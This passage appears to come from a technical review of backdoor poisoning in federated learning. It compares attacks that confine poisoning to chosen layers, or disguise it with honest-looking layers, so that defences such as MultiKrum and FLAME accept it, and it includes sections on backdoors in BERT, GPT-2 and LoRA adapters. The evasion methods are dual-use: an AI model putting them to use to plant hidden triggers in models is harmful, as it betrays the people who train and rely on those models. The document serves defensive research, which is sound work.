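Özfatura and colleagues later tested the accuracy-lowering version on ResNet-20, with five malicious clients out of 25 and IID data. Without an attack, the model reached 88.5 percent accuracy. When the shift was one standard deviation, MultiKrum accepted every malicious update and accuracy fell to 45 percent. At 1.5 standard deviations, it accepted none of them and accuracy was 87 percent. This attack shifts every parameter, and the shifts add up in the total distance, so dilution doesn't hide them once they are large enough. The trimmed mean had no such cut-off.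 At 1.5 standard deviations, it still let through a quarter of the malicious values, and accuracy stayed at 45 percent.

A rule that limits each weight separately doesn't limit the weights' combined effect on a logit, so an attacker who changes only the final layer can spread the change across many weights. Suppose an embedding has 512 equal, positive entries and a length of 10. Raising each of the 512 weights in one class's row by 0.01 raises that class's logit by about 2.3. If honest clients' weights routinely differ by more than 0.01, no single value looks unusual. This uniform shift would affect most inputs, so it is closer to sabotage than to a backdoor, but a more selective pattern of small shifts would also pass the rule.

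### Limits on length

A norm limit shortens or rejects updates that exceed a certain length. It misses the sign reversal in the angle illustration because reversing a vector doesn't change its length. It also misses a small addition. If an honest update has length 1, adding a final-layer change of length 0.3 at right angles to it increases the total length to only 1.04.

Large changes are easier to detect, but attackers often need them to compensate for averaging. Suppose the client from the angle illustration reverses the final layer's part of the update and also multiplies it by ten. The whole update is now 2.4 times as long as an honest one, which is easy to notice. But if the server only shortens the update to the honest length, it scales all layers by the same factor. The final layer's part is still reversed and 4.1 times its honest length, while the useful changes to the other layers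 shrink by more than half. The length limit does cap the damage, because the final layer's part can never be longer than the limit for the whole update, which in this example is about 4.5 times the layer's honest length.

Özfatura and colleagues found that shortening an update may not neutralise it either. They tested centered clipping, which limits how far each client's contribution can be from the previous round's aggregate, against the attack by Baruch and colleagues. The two strongest versions of the attack exceeded the limit, so the server shortened them, but accuracy fell to 50 percent. Clipping did not alter the direction of the malicious change, and the attackers kept pushing in nearly the same direction each round.

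### Evidence that the final layer can be a poor hiding place

Özfatura and colleagues designed an untargeted attack that makes larger changes to a small subset of the network's parameters. It became more successful when they limited the share of the final layer's parameters that received these larger changes. If only dilution mattered, concentrating the attack in the final layer should have made it harder to detect. The table shows the average accuracy of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 across eight defences, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. Random guessing would give 10 percent.

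| Client data | No limit on the final layer | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| IID | 45.2 | 42.1 |
| Non-IID | 25.9 | 13.2 |

They attribute this to the layer's larger weights and higher variance, which make changes there easier to detect by Euclidean distance. The results for individual defences mostly fit that explanation. On IID data, the limit reduced accuracy from 52.8 to 42.7 percent under a defence based on the geometric median, which gives less weight to updates far from the rest. Under MultiKrum, which also relies on distance, the limit made almost no difference, with accuracy at 15.5 percent without it and 16.3 percent with it.

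Limiting the first convolutional layer as well as the final one also often strengthened the attack, but not against every defence. In one set of runs on IID data, accuracy fell from 43.4 to 26.7 percent under Bulyan and from 66.8 to 60.9 percent under MultiKrum, but rose slightly under the trimmed mean, from 40.8 to 43.9 percent.

The limit also helped the attacker against GAS, a defence that splits each update into pieces and examines each piece separately. On non-IID data, accuracy under the version of GAS built on Bulyan was 64.3 percent without the limit, when the attack could concentrate in the final layer, but only 9.2 percent with it. The limit spread the larger changes more evenly, which left less for the server to find in any one piece.

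The malicious clients in these experiments altered parameters throughout the network, so the experiments don't test an attack on the final layer alone. The clients also aimed to ruin the model's overall accuracy, which may take a much larger change than planting a backdoor. How hard it is to hide a change to the final layer depends on how large the change must be compared with the ordinary differences between honest clients in that layer, and those differences vary with the network and the data.

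## Which layers carry a backdoor in practice?

Training on poisoned data changes every layer of a network, but the backdoor may depend on only a few of those changes. An attacker who knows which layers matter can leave the others at honest values and keep the total change small. Zhuang and colleagues found a way to identify these layers and used it to build a partial-layer attack that MultiKrum and FLAME usually accept. In some networks the poisoned layers include the final one, but the experiments never poisoned the final layer alone.

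### Layer substitution

The method requires an honest and a poisoned version of the same network. The client trains the global model on clean data until it converges, which gives the honest version. To get the poisoned version, the client trains the honest one further on data with the trigger until it learns the backdoor. Because the two versions have the same structure and one was trained from the other, a layer from either can replace the same layer in the other.

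The client now replaces one layer of the poisoned model with its honest version, measures the backdoor success rate on triggered images it has held back, restores the poisoned layer and moves on to the next. A large drop means that the backdoor relied on that layer. The client ranks the layers by the size of the drop, then copies poisoned layers into the honest model, highest-ranked first, until the backdoor success rate reaches a set fraction of the poisoned model's, 95 percent in the main experiments. These copied layers are the backdoor-critical layers.

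Suppose the poisoned model's backdoor success rate is 96 percent. Replacing its layer A with the honest version cuts the rate to 15 percent, replacing layer B instead cuts it to 60, and replacing any other layer makes little difference. Copying the poisoned layer A into the honest model gives a rate of 70 percent, and adding the poisoned layer B raises it to 93. This exceeds the threshold of 95 percent of 96, or about 91, so the search stops with A and B.

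Zhuang and colleagues count each weight matrix and each bias vector as a separate layer, so ResNet-18 has 62 layers by their count. They never found a bias vector to be critical, which is unsurprising because changing only a bias makes a poor backdoor.

Swapping one layer at a time can miss layers that carry the backdoor. If either of two layers can sustain it alone, replacing just one leaves the success rate high, and both look unimportant. The success rate can also drop merely because the honest layer fits badly between its poisoned neighbours. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues, 2026), which builds on the method, reports that copying poisoned layers into an honest model often lowers both its accuracy on clean inputs and the backdoor success rate. The ranking is therefore a better guide to which layers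 an attacker can use than to where the network stores the backdoor.

### In a small network, the critical layer is not the last one

In the simplest case, a five-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST (a set of small greyscale images of clothing), only the fc1 weight matrix carried the backdoor. Replacing fc1 with the honest model's version disabled the backdoor, and copying fc1 alone into the honest model installed it. Copying every layer except fc1 had little effect.

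The layer fc1 is the first of two fully connected layers. The second is the output layer, and fc1 is far larger. The network takes images of 28 by 28 pixels and applies two convolutions with 3-by-3 filters. If these use no padding, they shrink the image to 24 by 24, and pooling then halves it to 12 by 12. With 64 channels, fc1 receives 9,216 numbers, which it turns into an embedding of 128.

| Layer | Parameters | Share of the network (%) |
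|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 320 | 0.03 |
| Second convolution | 18,496 | 1.5 |
| First fully connected layer (fc1) | 1,179,776 | 98.3 |
| Output layer | 1,290 | 0.1 |

With padded convolutions, fc1 would have an even larger share. So although the attack on this network poisons one layer out of five, that layer holds nearly all the parameters. A distance computed over the whole update therefore mostly measures the change in fc1, and the other layers can't dilute the poisoning much. The experiments support this. To get past the defences, Zhuang and colleagues had to weaken the poisoned layer by mixing it with an average of honest ones, and both MultiKrum and FLAME detected stronger versions. They didn't need this mixing for the larger networks.

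fc1 produces the embedding, which helps explain why it was enough. A poisoned fc1 can give triggered images an embedding typical of the attacker's class, and an honest output layer will then assign them to that class. A poisoned output layer on top of an honest fc1 did not work. An attack on the final layer alone might still succeed, though, because that output layer had been trained to fit a poisoned fc1, while an attacker confined to the output layer would fit it to the honest embeddings.

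### In ResNet-18, it depends on the trigger

The result was different for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which Zhuang and colleagues tested with three trigger patterns (a square, an apple and a watermark). The final layer's weight matrix was critical for all three, but always together with some convolutional layers, and the set of layers varied with the pattern. This fits the algebra of the final layer, which can respond to a trigger only if earlier layers shift the embedding.

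The critical layers differed for other kinds of trigger. When the trigger was a photo filter applied to the whole image, three convolutional layers were critical and the final layer was not, so a defender who inspected only the final layer would have checked none of the critical layers. When a neural network generated a new trigger for each image, 17 layers were critical, compared with about four for a simple pattern.

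Starting from other random weights produced much the same critical layers in ResNet-18, and moving the trigger around the image did not change the result in the small network. Slower and longer training increased the number of critical layers in ResNet-18, but never to more than ten of its 62 layers.

The critical layers also change somewhat during federated training. When the attackers identified them only in the first round and reused the list, the backdoor success rate was 37.9 percent, even though the server used plain averaging. When they identified the layers again every round, the rate was about 95 percent. Foroughi and colleagues found that identifying the layers less often made little difference, but they still updated the list during training. A defender can't rely on a fixed list for every network and trigger either, and Abacha and colleagues designed their defence to select the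 layers again each round.

### The layer-wise poisoning attack

In the attack that Zhuang and colleagues built on this method, a malicious client sends a model that combines poisoned critical layers with honest versions of the rest. It takes the honest layers from the average of several honest models trained by the attacker's clients. That average is likely to be closer to the centre of the honest updates than a typical honest client's update is. The attacker also simulates the server's check and poisons fewer layers if the simulated server rejects the update.

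Training ran for 200 rounds, and one of the ten clients in each round was malicious. For comparison, Zhuang and colleagues ran an ordinary backdoor attack, in which the malicious client trained the whole model on data that was half poisoned. The trigger was a small square in the corner of the image. The table shows the malicious acceptance rates in percent.

| Network and client data | MultiKrum, ordinary attack | MultiKrum, layer-wise attack | FLAME, ordinary attack | FLAME, layer-wise attack |
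|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, IID | 0.5 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG19, non-IID | 10.1 | 91.0 | 16.6 | 93.0 |
| ResNet-18, IID | 0.0 | 94.4 | 0.2 | 99.0 |
| ResNet-18, non-IID | 3.0 | 93.0 | 5.6 | 93.0 |
| Small network, IID | 0.0 | 68.1 | 0.0 | 99.0 |
| Small network, non-IID | 0.0 | 78.1 | 0.3 | 100.0 |

The accepted malicious updates produced working backdoors. On non-IID data, the average backdoor success rate under MultiKrum was 76 percent for VGG19, 90 percent for ResNet-18 and 75 percent for the small network. Under FLAME, the rates were 61, 90 and 75 percent. The ordinary attack stayed below 8 percent in all six cases.

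The defences accepted malicious updates more often than honest ones. For VGG19 on IID data, FLAME accepted every malicious update but only 56 percent of the honest ones. FLAME keeps a cluster of at least six of the ten updates, and keeping exactly six, one malicious and five honest, would give these rates. An update that matches the honest average outside its backdoored layers is close to all the others, so even a small cluster tends to include it.

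Poisoning only a few layers helps malicious updates get accepted even without the disguise. Zhuang and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on non-IID data without the averaging and without adjusting the number of poisoned layers. The malicious acceptance rate fell from 93 to 52 percent, still far above the 3 to 6 percent for the ordinary attack. The backdoor success rate fell only from 91 to 88 percent, so the attacker didn't need every malicious update to be accepted.

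An attack that changes few parameters can still be detected. In another attack that Zhuang and colleagues tested, the client replaces a narrow path through the network, about 3 percent of its parameters. On IID data, this backdoor worked on 98 percent of triggered images under plain averaging, but on only 3 percent under MultiKrum and 4 percent under FLAME, because the few changes were large. They also poisoned the whole of ResNet-18, with a penalty for moving away from the global model. This backdoor worked on 94 percent of triggered images under FLAME, slightly more than the layer-wise attack. MultiKrum rejected every one of these updates, so only the layer-wise attack got past it in these tests.

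Against FLTrust, targeting only some layers did not improve the attacker's results. The ordinary attack succeeded on 67 percent of triggered images with VGG19 and 76 percent with ResNet-18. The layer-wise attack averaged 65 and 72 percent, with large differences between runs. The layer-wise attack also got past a version of MultiKrum that checks each layer separately, and past FLARE, which compares embeddings.

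Under FLAME on non-IID data, the attack left accuracy on normal images lower than the ordinary attack did, by about six percentage points for VGG19 and five for ResNet-18. A server with good test data might notice that difference. In further tests on ResNet-18, the attack still worked when 2 percent of clients were malicious (one poisoned update every five rounds), but not when 1 percent were. It also failed against MultiKrum when the clients' data were extremely uneven, though the model's accuracy on normal images was below 40 percent in that setting.

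### What happens if the attacker picks other layers

A partial-layer attack might succeed only because it changes little, whichever layers it poisons. To test this, Zhuang and colleagues had the malicious clients poison the same number of layers, chosen at random from the non-critical ones. They used CIFAR-10 with IID data and FLAME as the defence.

| Network | Layers poisoned | Malicious acceptance rate (%) | Backdoor success rate (%) |
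|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | All (ordinary attack) | 16.58 | 2.58 |
| VGG19 | Critical | 100 | 83.86 |
| VGG19 | Non-critical, same number | 98.5 | 3.36 |
| ResNet-18 | All (ordinary attack) | 0.17 | 3.33 |
| ResNet-18 | Critical | 100 | 89.9 |
| ResNet-18 | Non-critical, same number | 98.5 | 46.48 |

(The text of the paper swaps the two acceptance rates for the ordinary attack. The 16.58 percent for VGG19 also matches the earlier result on non-IID data, where the IID figure was zero, so it may be a slip. Either value is low.)

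FLAME accepted the updates almost regardless of which layers the attacker had poisoned. In VGG19, the choice of layers determined whether the backdoor worked. The choice mattered much less in ResNet-18, where poisoning the supposedly non-critical layers still produced a backdoor that worked nearly half the time. We would expect this if several layers can stand in for one another, which substituting layers one at a time tends to miss. In a separate test, the attack kept a high success rate even after Zhuang and colleagues randomly removed 60 percent of the critical layers from the attacker's list.

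Whether a layer is critical is therefore a matter of degree, at least in some networks. Protecting only the critical layers of ResNet-18 would weaken the attack but might not stop it.

### A second study with different numbers

Foroughi and colleagues tried to fix the mismatch between poisoned layers and the honest layers around them. Their Layer Smoothing attack inserts the poisoned critical layers into the honest model, freezes everything else, and trains the inserted layers a little longer on poisoned data so that they adapt to the honest features they will receive. As in the earlier attack, the client fills the remaining layers with an average of honest models.

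They used almost the same design as Zhuang and colleagues, with the same three networks. They also tested the earlier layer-wise attack, but FLAME accepted it much less often than in the original study. The table gives malicious acceptance rates, in percent, under FLAME on non-IID data.

| Network | Ordinary attack | Layer-wise attack, Zhuang and colleagues | Layer-wise attack, Foroughi and colleagues | Layer Smoothing |
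|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5.6 | 93.0 | 57.0 | 89.5 |
| VGG19 | 16.6 | 93.0 | 65.5 | 97.0 |
| Small network | 0.3 | 100.0 | 46.5 | 97.0 |

The two papers give identical figures for the ordinary attack, so Foroughi and colleagues probably took theirs from the earlier paper and reran only the layer-wise attack. Their rates for that attack are lower than the earlier paper's, so its stealth seems to depend on details of the implementation. The lower rates are still many times those of the ordinary attack. They are also close to the 52 percent that Zhuang and colleagues measured for ResNet-18 without the disguise, though that may be a coincidence.

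Layer Smoothing's higher acceptance rates did not always make the backdoor more effective. Under FLAME, the backdoor success rate rose clearly only for ResNet-18, from 82 percent with the layer-wise attack to 97 percent with Layer Smoothing. For VGG19 it was 92.5 percent with the layer-wise attack and 93.0 percent with Layer Smoothing, and for the small network it was about 66 percent with both. Under MultiKrum, the gains were 8 points for ResNet-18, 31 for VGG19 and 4 for the small network. These figures come from the best runs, so they may overstate what an attacker can usually expect.

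The study also tested the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which don't suffer from dilution, but neither helped much. In ResNet-18 and VGG19, both partial-layer attacks succeeded against them on about 90 to 96 percent of triggered images, and the ordinary attack succeeded on 66 to 71 percent. With one malicious client in ten, the attacker evidently didn't need extreme values in any single parameter.

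### Language models

The final layer looks even less important in language models. Zhuang and colleagues applied layer substitution to BERT and DistilBERT, two transformer networks, after training them to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The critical layers were attention layers, mainly in the later blocks, and linear layers inside the blocks. The final classification layer was not critical in either model.

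*SDBA* (Choe, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether one type of layer can carry a backdoor on its own, by training the backdoor into that type and leaving the other layers clean. Layer substitution instead starts from a model poisoned in every layer and shows which layers the backdoor relies on. In *SDBA*'s tests on GPT-2, a small text-generating transformer, the most effective target was the first linear layer of the feed-forward part of each block. These layers respond to patterns in the text, which may be why they are good at recognising a trigger.

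The two methods gave different results for the LSTM, an older type of network, which both groups trained to predict the next word in Reddit posts. Substitution pointed to the layer that turns words into vectors, which Choe and colleagues call the encoder. Their own tests pointed to the next layer, which feeds those vectors into the network's memory. Neither study singled out the output layer.

Choe and colleagues then poisoned only the selected layers in federated training. With GPT-2, the attack ran for 30 rounds, with one malicious client among the ten in each round. When the server limited the length of updates, the backdoor success rate stayed above 50 percent for 561 rounds, compared with 423 for Neurotoxin, an earlier attack that is designed to last but doesn't select layers. They did not test GPT-2 against MultiKrum or FLAME because comparing so many parameters between clients would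 have taken too much computation. The experiment therefore shows that a backdoor in a few layers can last in a transformer, but not that it would get past those two defences.

#### Adapters

People who fine-tune large language models often train only an adapter. In the most common method, LoRA, the original weight matrix W stays frozen and training adds a correction BA, where B and A are much thinner matrices. This suits federated learning because clients only have to send B and A. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used an adapter with 16.8 million parameters for a version of Llama 2 with 6.7 billion, or about 0.25 percent as many.

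An adapter can carry a backdoor without any change to the output layer. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters for a small Qwen model to recognise malicious prompts. The training was central rather than federated, and the adapters covered only the attention and feed-forward layers. After training with 25 poisoned examples, about 4 percent of the training set, the model classified every malicious test prompt as harmless when the prompt cited a particular internet standard. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts remained about 95 percent.

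To locate the backdoor, Lelle ran a poisoned adapter on 30 triggered prompts and replaced the outputs of selected layers with those from a clean adapter. The backdoor worked on 73 percent of them without any replacement. Replacing the output of the last feed-forward matrix in each of four consecutive blocks, about two thirds of the way through the network, cut this to 3 percent. Doing the same with one of the attention matrices never brought it below 47 percent. The experiment used only one poisoned adapter and one clean one, so the exact location may not generalise.

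In the poisoned adapters, the corrections to the feed-forward matrix with the strongest effect had grown by 1.9 percent on average, less than the 2.9 percent for another feed-forward matrix. A defender who looks for the largest weight changes may therefore find signs of poisoning but miss the layer that carries the backdoor.

Even those signs may not carry over to larger models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the spread of correction sizes across layers separated all the poisoned adapters from the clean ones. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the same measure did little better than chance, because the random starting point of training affected the sizes more than the poison did.

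Whole-update checks have had mixed results on federated adapters. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, studied honest clients that had unknowingly collected poisoned data. When poisoned data made up 10 percent of the training data and was spread across all clients, the backdoor success rate was 93 to 99.5 percent. Krum and FreqFed, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in updates, kept the rate near zero as long as most clients had clean data, but both failed once clients with poisoned data were in the majority.

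Chen and colleagues found much weaker protection with up to four malicious clients out of ten. In a test on Llama 2, FLAME caught only 16 percent of the malicious clients and rejected 50 percent of the honest ones. Across five attacks, the backdoor success rate averaged 74 percent under FLAME and 68 percent under plain averaging, so FLAME may have made the attacks more successful. FreqFed caught 23 percent of malicious clients. Zhao and colleagues used IID data in their main experiments and Chen and colleagues did not, which could explain part of the difference.

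Chen and colleagues attribute this to the malicious updates resembling one another more than the honest ones did, a pattern FoolsGold also relies on. A defence that removes outliers therefore tends to remove honest clients. Their own defence, FedGraph, connects clients whose adapter updates point in similar directions and looks for unusual positions in the resulting network. It caught 95.5 percent of malicious clients and wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of honest ones. FedGraph compares whole adapters, so whole-update checks can work, at least when several attackers poison all the adapter's layers in a similar way. The attackers here did not try to confine the backdoor to a few layers.

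The language models in these tests performed poorly, which limits what we can conclude from the results. Chen and colleagues reported perplexity, a score for how poorly a model predicts text, above 100,000 under both plain averaging and FLAME, and 353 under FedGraph. A working language model should score far lower than any of these. Chen and colleagues also warn that inspecting layers separately could cause false alarms, because updates to different layers of a language model depend heavily on one another, but they did not test this.

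Adapters raise a further problem for layer-by-layer checks, because each correction is a product of two matrices, B and A. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) describes an attack on systems that average the A matrices and the B matrices separately. For example, if the matrices were single numbers, one client could send B = 2 and A = 0, and another B = 0 and A = 2. Both products are zero, so neither client's correction changes the model. But A and B each average to 1, so the product of the averages is 1. The attack uses this gap to steer the combined model with updates that look harmless to conventional defences.

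## What traces does poisoning leave in the final layer's weights and biases?

Even when a backdoor depends mainly on earlier layers, training on poisoned data also changes the final layer. These changes are easier to interpret than those in earlier layers because each row of W and each bias belongs to one class, so the update shows roughly which labels the client trained on. Several defences use this to look for clients that have relabelled many examples as one class. Their main difficulty is that an honest client may also have many examples of one class.

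### How the labels enter the gradient

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives to the correct label y. In terms of the logits, the loss is

L = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Its derivative with respect to the logit z_k is p_k − 1 if k is the label and p_k if it isn't. The logit is z_k = w_k·h + b_k, where w_k is row k of W, so the bias has the same derivative as the logit, and the row has that derivative times h:

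∂L/∂b_k = p_k − y_k and ∂L/∂w_k = (p_k − y_k) h

Here y_k is 1 for the example's label and 0 for every other class. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so each example raises the bias of its own label and lowers the biases of the other classes. The gradient of b_k, averaged over a client's examples, is the model's mean probability for class k minus the share of examples labeled k.

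Suppose a client has 100 examples, ten from each of ten classes, and an untrained model that gives every class a probability of 0.1. The average bias gradients are all zero. If the client relabels half of each other class as the target t, the target's share of the labels rises from 10 to 55 percent and every other class's share falls to 5 percent. The average bias gradient is then 0.10 − 0.55 = −0.45 for t and 0.10 − 0.05 = +0.05 for each of the others.

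An honest client with 55 percent of its examples in class t and 5 percent in each other class sends the same bias gradient as the poisoned one. This is the main objection to detecting poisoning from labels, and such clients need not be rare. If each client's class mix is drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.5, as in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, about 9 percent of honest clients have a class that makes up at least 55 percent of their data. With α = 1, less than 1 percent do.

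The ambiguity also depends on how far training has progressed. Once the model is accurate, an honest client's examples produce almost no gradient, whatever their mix, because p_k is already close to y_k. The poisoned client still has 45 examples whose labels contradict the model. (It relabelled 50, but five of those were in class t already.)

| Client | Untrained model: gradient for t | Untrained model: each other class | Accurate model: gradient for t | Accurate model: each other class |
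|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, balanced | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, 55 percent in t | −0.45 | +0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Poisoned | −0.45 | +0.05 | −0.45 | +0.05 |

Real models fall between these extremes, and clients usually take many training steps before sending an update, which makes the figures less exact. The trace also weakens once the global model has learned the backdoor, because the model already gives triggered images the attacker's label.

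The weight rows contain information that the biases lack. The honest client's row for t moves towards the embeddings of real t images, while the poisoned client's row moves towards a mixture of all ten classes. But a defence that sums each row into one number loses most of this difference, because if all embeddings have about the same sum, the row's total is just the bias gradient times a constant.

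*Anomaly Localization in Model Gradients Under Backdoor Attacks Against Federated Learning* (Bilgin, 2021) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that the backdoor in a malicious update shows up in the final layer's biases.

### DeepSight: how many labels did the client train on?

Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *DeepSight*, start from the size of the changes to each class's parameters. They define the energy of class k as the sum of the absolute changes to its bias and to all the weights in its row. Squaring the energies and dividing by their total gives the normalised update energies:

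C_k = E_k² / Σⱼ Eⱼ²

These values don't change when an attacker enlarges the whole update by a constant factor so that it survives the averaging.

The server then counts the classes whose normalised energy exceeds a fraction of the largest normalised energy. The fraction is 1 percent or one divided by the number of classes, whichever is larger. Rieger and colleagues call this count the threshold exceedings. A low count suggests that the client trained mostly on a few labels. If we use only the biases from the example, the poisoned client has a normalised energy of 0.9 for t and about 0.01 for each other class. The threshold is a tenth of 0.9, or 0.09, so the count is one. A client with equal energies in all ten classes has a count of ten.

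DeepSight uses the count as follows:

1. The server marks an update as suspicious if its count is no more than half the median count.
2. It groups the updates in three ways: by their normalised energies, by the angles between their final-layer bias changes, and by how each client's model changes the outputs on random inputs. It then merges the three groupings into one.
3. It rejects every update in a group if at least a third of the group is suspicious.
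4. It shortens any remaining update that is longer than the median and averages the results.

The last step is meant to put the attacker in a dilemma. Using a lot of poisoned data results in a low count, while using only a little produces a weak backdoor that the length limit and the honest majority can suppress.

DeepSight accommodates non-IID data mainly through the median. If most honest clients have few labels, the median count is low and the server flags hardly anyone. The grouping can also protect an honest client with an unusual count if most clients in its group look normal. It offers less protection to a small group of honest clients with the same lopsided data, because the server may mark them all as suspicious.

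#### What the filter caught

In the 2022 experiments, DeepSight cut the backdoor success rate from 100 percent to zero on both main tasks, predicting the next word and detecting malware in network traffic. Every update it rejected was malicious. FLGuard, an earlier version of FLAME, also stopped both backdoors, but only 20 percent of the updates it rejected in the word-prediction task were malicious.

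DeepSight kept the backdoor success rate at zero for all 24 types of household device, and average accuracy on normal traffic fell only from 97.2 to 96.5 percent. For one smart light bulb, though, accuracy fell from 100 to 84 percent.

These success rates are for the whole pipeline, and the final-layer inspection was not always responsible for them. Rieger and colleagues tested the parts separately on backdoors covering different numbers of malware behaviours. The table gives the average backdoor success rates in percent.

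| Behaviours covered | No defence | Length limit only | Filter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 80.3 | 56.2 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 41.7 | 13.9 | 30.4 | 0.3 |
| 13 | 43.9 | 11.5 | 42.9 | 1.1 |

The filter stopped the simplest backdoor completely but did almost nothing against the most complex one, which spread its training over more varied data. It also missed all 25 malicious clients when they poisoned 5 percent of their data, and six of them at 8 or 10 percent. The length limit still kept the backdoor from working.

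On CIFAR-10, the filter appears to have contributed nothing. A fifth of the clients were malicious, and so were a fifth of the updates that DeepSight accepted, so it let all the malicious updates through. The backdoor success rate still fell from 100 percent to zero, so the length limit must have stopped the attack. The same happened when each client had images of only one class. The filter couldn't distinguish clients by label mix, but it didn't reject any honest ones.

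Rieger and colleagues also tested an attacker who avoids the inspection by not training the final layer. In the malware task, the attacker's model failed to learn the backdoor, even after up to 100,000 passes over data that was 90 percent poisoned. But in the small image classifier that Zhuang and colleagues tested, poisoning the second-to-last layer was enough to plant a backdoor.

Later attackers have also adapted. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Federated Learning through Frequency Domain*, note that an earlier attack was designed to keep its updates close to the honest average, but they still stood out in the output layer. Their own attack identifies the neurons that contribute most to the backdoor and pulls those neurons' parameters towards those of an honestly trained model. They report that it gets past FLAME and DeepSight.

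### Comparing clients' final-layer gradients

Defenses can also compare the clients' final-layer gradients with one another, as FoolsGold does. *FL-Defender* (Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer, 2022) studied backdoors and label flipping, in which the attacker relabels one class as another without adding a trigger. A client that relabels dogs as cats pushes the dog and cat outputs in the opposite direction from honest clients. A backdoor should be harder to see, because the attacker also trains on clean dog images with the correct label, which partly cancels the effect.

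In a test with 20 ResNet-18 updates, four of them poisoned, comparing only the final layer was not enough to tell malicious clients from honest ones. The final-layer gradients of both groups had similar lengths and similar angles to the average, even with IID data. The parameters of the eight classes that the attack didn't involve obscured the difference.

FL-Defender therefore computes the cosine similarity between every pair of clients' final-layer gradients, which gives each client a list of similarities. It compresses each list to two numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. The server measures how closely each client's pair of numbers aligns with the median pair and adds up these alignment scores over the rounds. It then gives zero weight to every client whose total is below the first quartile. This excludes about a quarter of the clients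 even when no one is attacking, which fits the assumption that at most a fifth are malicious.

The table shows the dog-to-cat attack's success rate, in percent, on CIFAR-10 in these 2022 tests, with four malicious clients out of 20. Even without an attack, the model trained with plain averaging labelled about 15 percent of dogs as cats.

| Client data | Plain averaging | MultiKrum | FoolsGold | FL-Defender |
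|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 33.6 | 37.7 | 16.4 | 15.0 |
| Non-IID (α = 1) | 29.6 | 51.5 | 25.5 | 16.6 |

FL-Defender resisted backdoors on CIFAR-10 with IID data and on non-IID handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10 with non-IID data, every defence performed poorly, though FL-Defender did best. A related paper, *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022), narrows the comparison further, to the gradients of the two classes that the attacker seems to be swapping.

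#### FedGrad

Nguyen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *FedGrad*, designed their defence around the way honest clients change during training. In the early rounds with non-IID data, malicious updates stand out by their similarity, as FoolsGold assumes, but later the honest ones converge too. FedGrad therefore uses two filters, and the second starts only after a set number of rounds. (One equation in the paper sets the bias gradients of the classes other than the label to zero. They are p_k, as derived above.)

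The first filter measures how each client's final-layer weights deviate from the average and computes the cosine between that deviation and the average gradient. Malicious clients should have a higher cosine. The cut-off is never above the median, so the filter flags about half of the clients or more every round.

The second filter adds up the gradient in each class's row, compares these totals and the bias gradients across clients, and splits the clients into two groups. It then finds the client whose whole model is closest to its neighbours, much as Krum does, and treats that client's group as benign, whatever its size. Finally, a trust score based on past rounds clears clients that the filters have rarely flagged.

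The tests used edge-case backdoors, in which the attacker relabels unusual inputs that honest clients are unlikely to have. On CIFAR-10, a quarter of the clients were malicious, and half of each class's examples went to one tenth of the clients.

| Parts of FedGrad in use | Malicious clients flagged (%) | Honest clients flagged (%) | Backdoor success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | 95 | 36 | 48.2 |
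| Second filter | 68 | 35 | 76.0 |
| Both filters | 100 | 43 | 3.0 |
| Both filters and trust scores | 100 | 30 | 2.5 |

Even when only one malicious client in 20 went undetected, the backdoor worked nearly half the time. The full system caught every malicious client but also rejected 30 percent of honest ones. Rejecting them reduced accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10, where the remaining honest clients presumably covered all the classes. It could do more harm where a few clients hold the only examples of a rare class.

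FedGrad and FL-Defender, like FoolsGold, work best when the same clients return. *FedBlock* (2024) later reused the class-by-class gradient totals in a blockchain-based system. It also relies on attackers resembling one another, and the paper notes that two clients can have similar totals without having similar gradients.

### Using only the biases

A ten-class model has only ten final-layer biases, so checking just these takes little computation and exposes less of each update to the server. Wilkerson, Lama and colleagues at the University of Texas at San Antonio built a defence on these biases in *Efficient Backdoor Defense for Federated Learning with Partial Model Inspection*.

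For each client, the server computes the minimum, maximum, standard deviation and skewness (a measure of lopsidedness) of the changes to the final-layer biases. It accepts the client if the minimum, the maximum and at least one of the other two measures are within limits set at percentiles across the clients in that round. Since a client's maximum has to be below the median maximum across clients, at most half of the clients can pass, even when all of them are honest.

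The check worked well on IID data when one of ten clients was malicious and relabelled half of its images from one class. With a small network on CIFAR-10, it cut the backdoor success rate from 91 to 8 percent, but accuracy fell from 79.5 to 73.7 percent. MultiKrum left the backdoor success rate above 99 percent.

The relabelling raises the target class's share of the labels only from about 10 to 15 percent, but this shift is easy to see when honest clients have IID data. If each holds 5,000 randomly chosen images, the standard deviation of a class's share is about 0.4 percentage points. If the class mixes came from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 1, the standard deviation would be about nine points, and the five-point shift would be hidden by the variation among honest clients.

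Wilkerson and colleagues saw such an overlap in a non-IID test on handwritten digits from 3,383 clients. In one of the most difficult rounds, the minimum and maximum bias changes did not separate malicious clients from honest ones. They therefore combined the check with robust learning rate, a method that reverses the server's step for any parameter where too few clients agree on the direction. The table gives backdoor success rates in percent after 200 rounds.

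| Malicious clients | Bias check | Robust learning rate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 30 percent | 98.7 | 99.9 | 1.5 |

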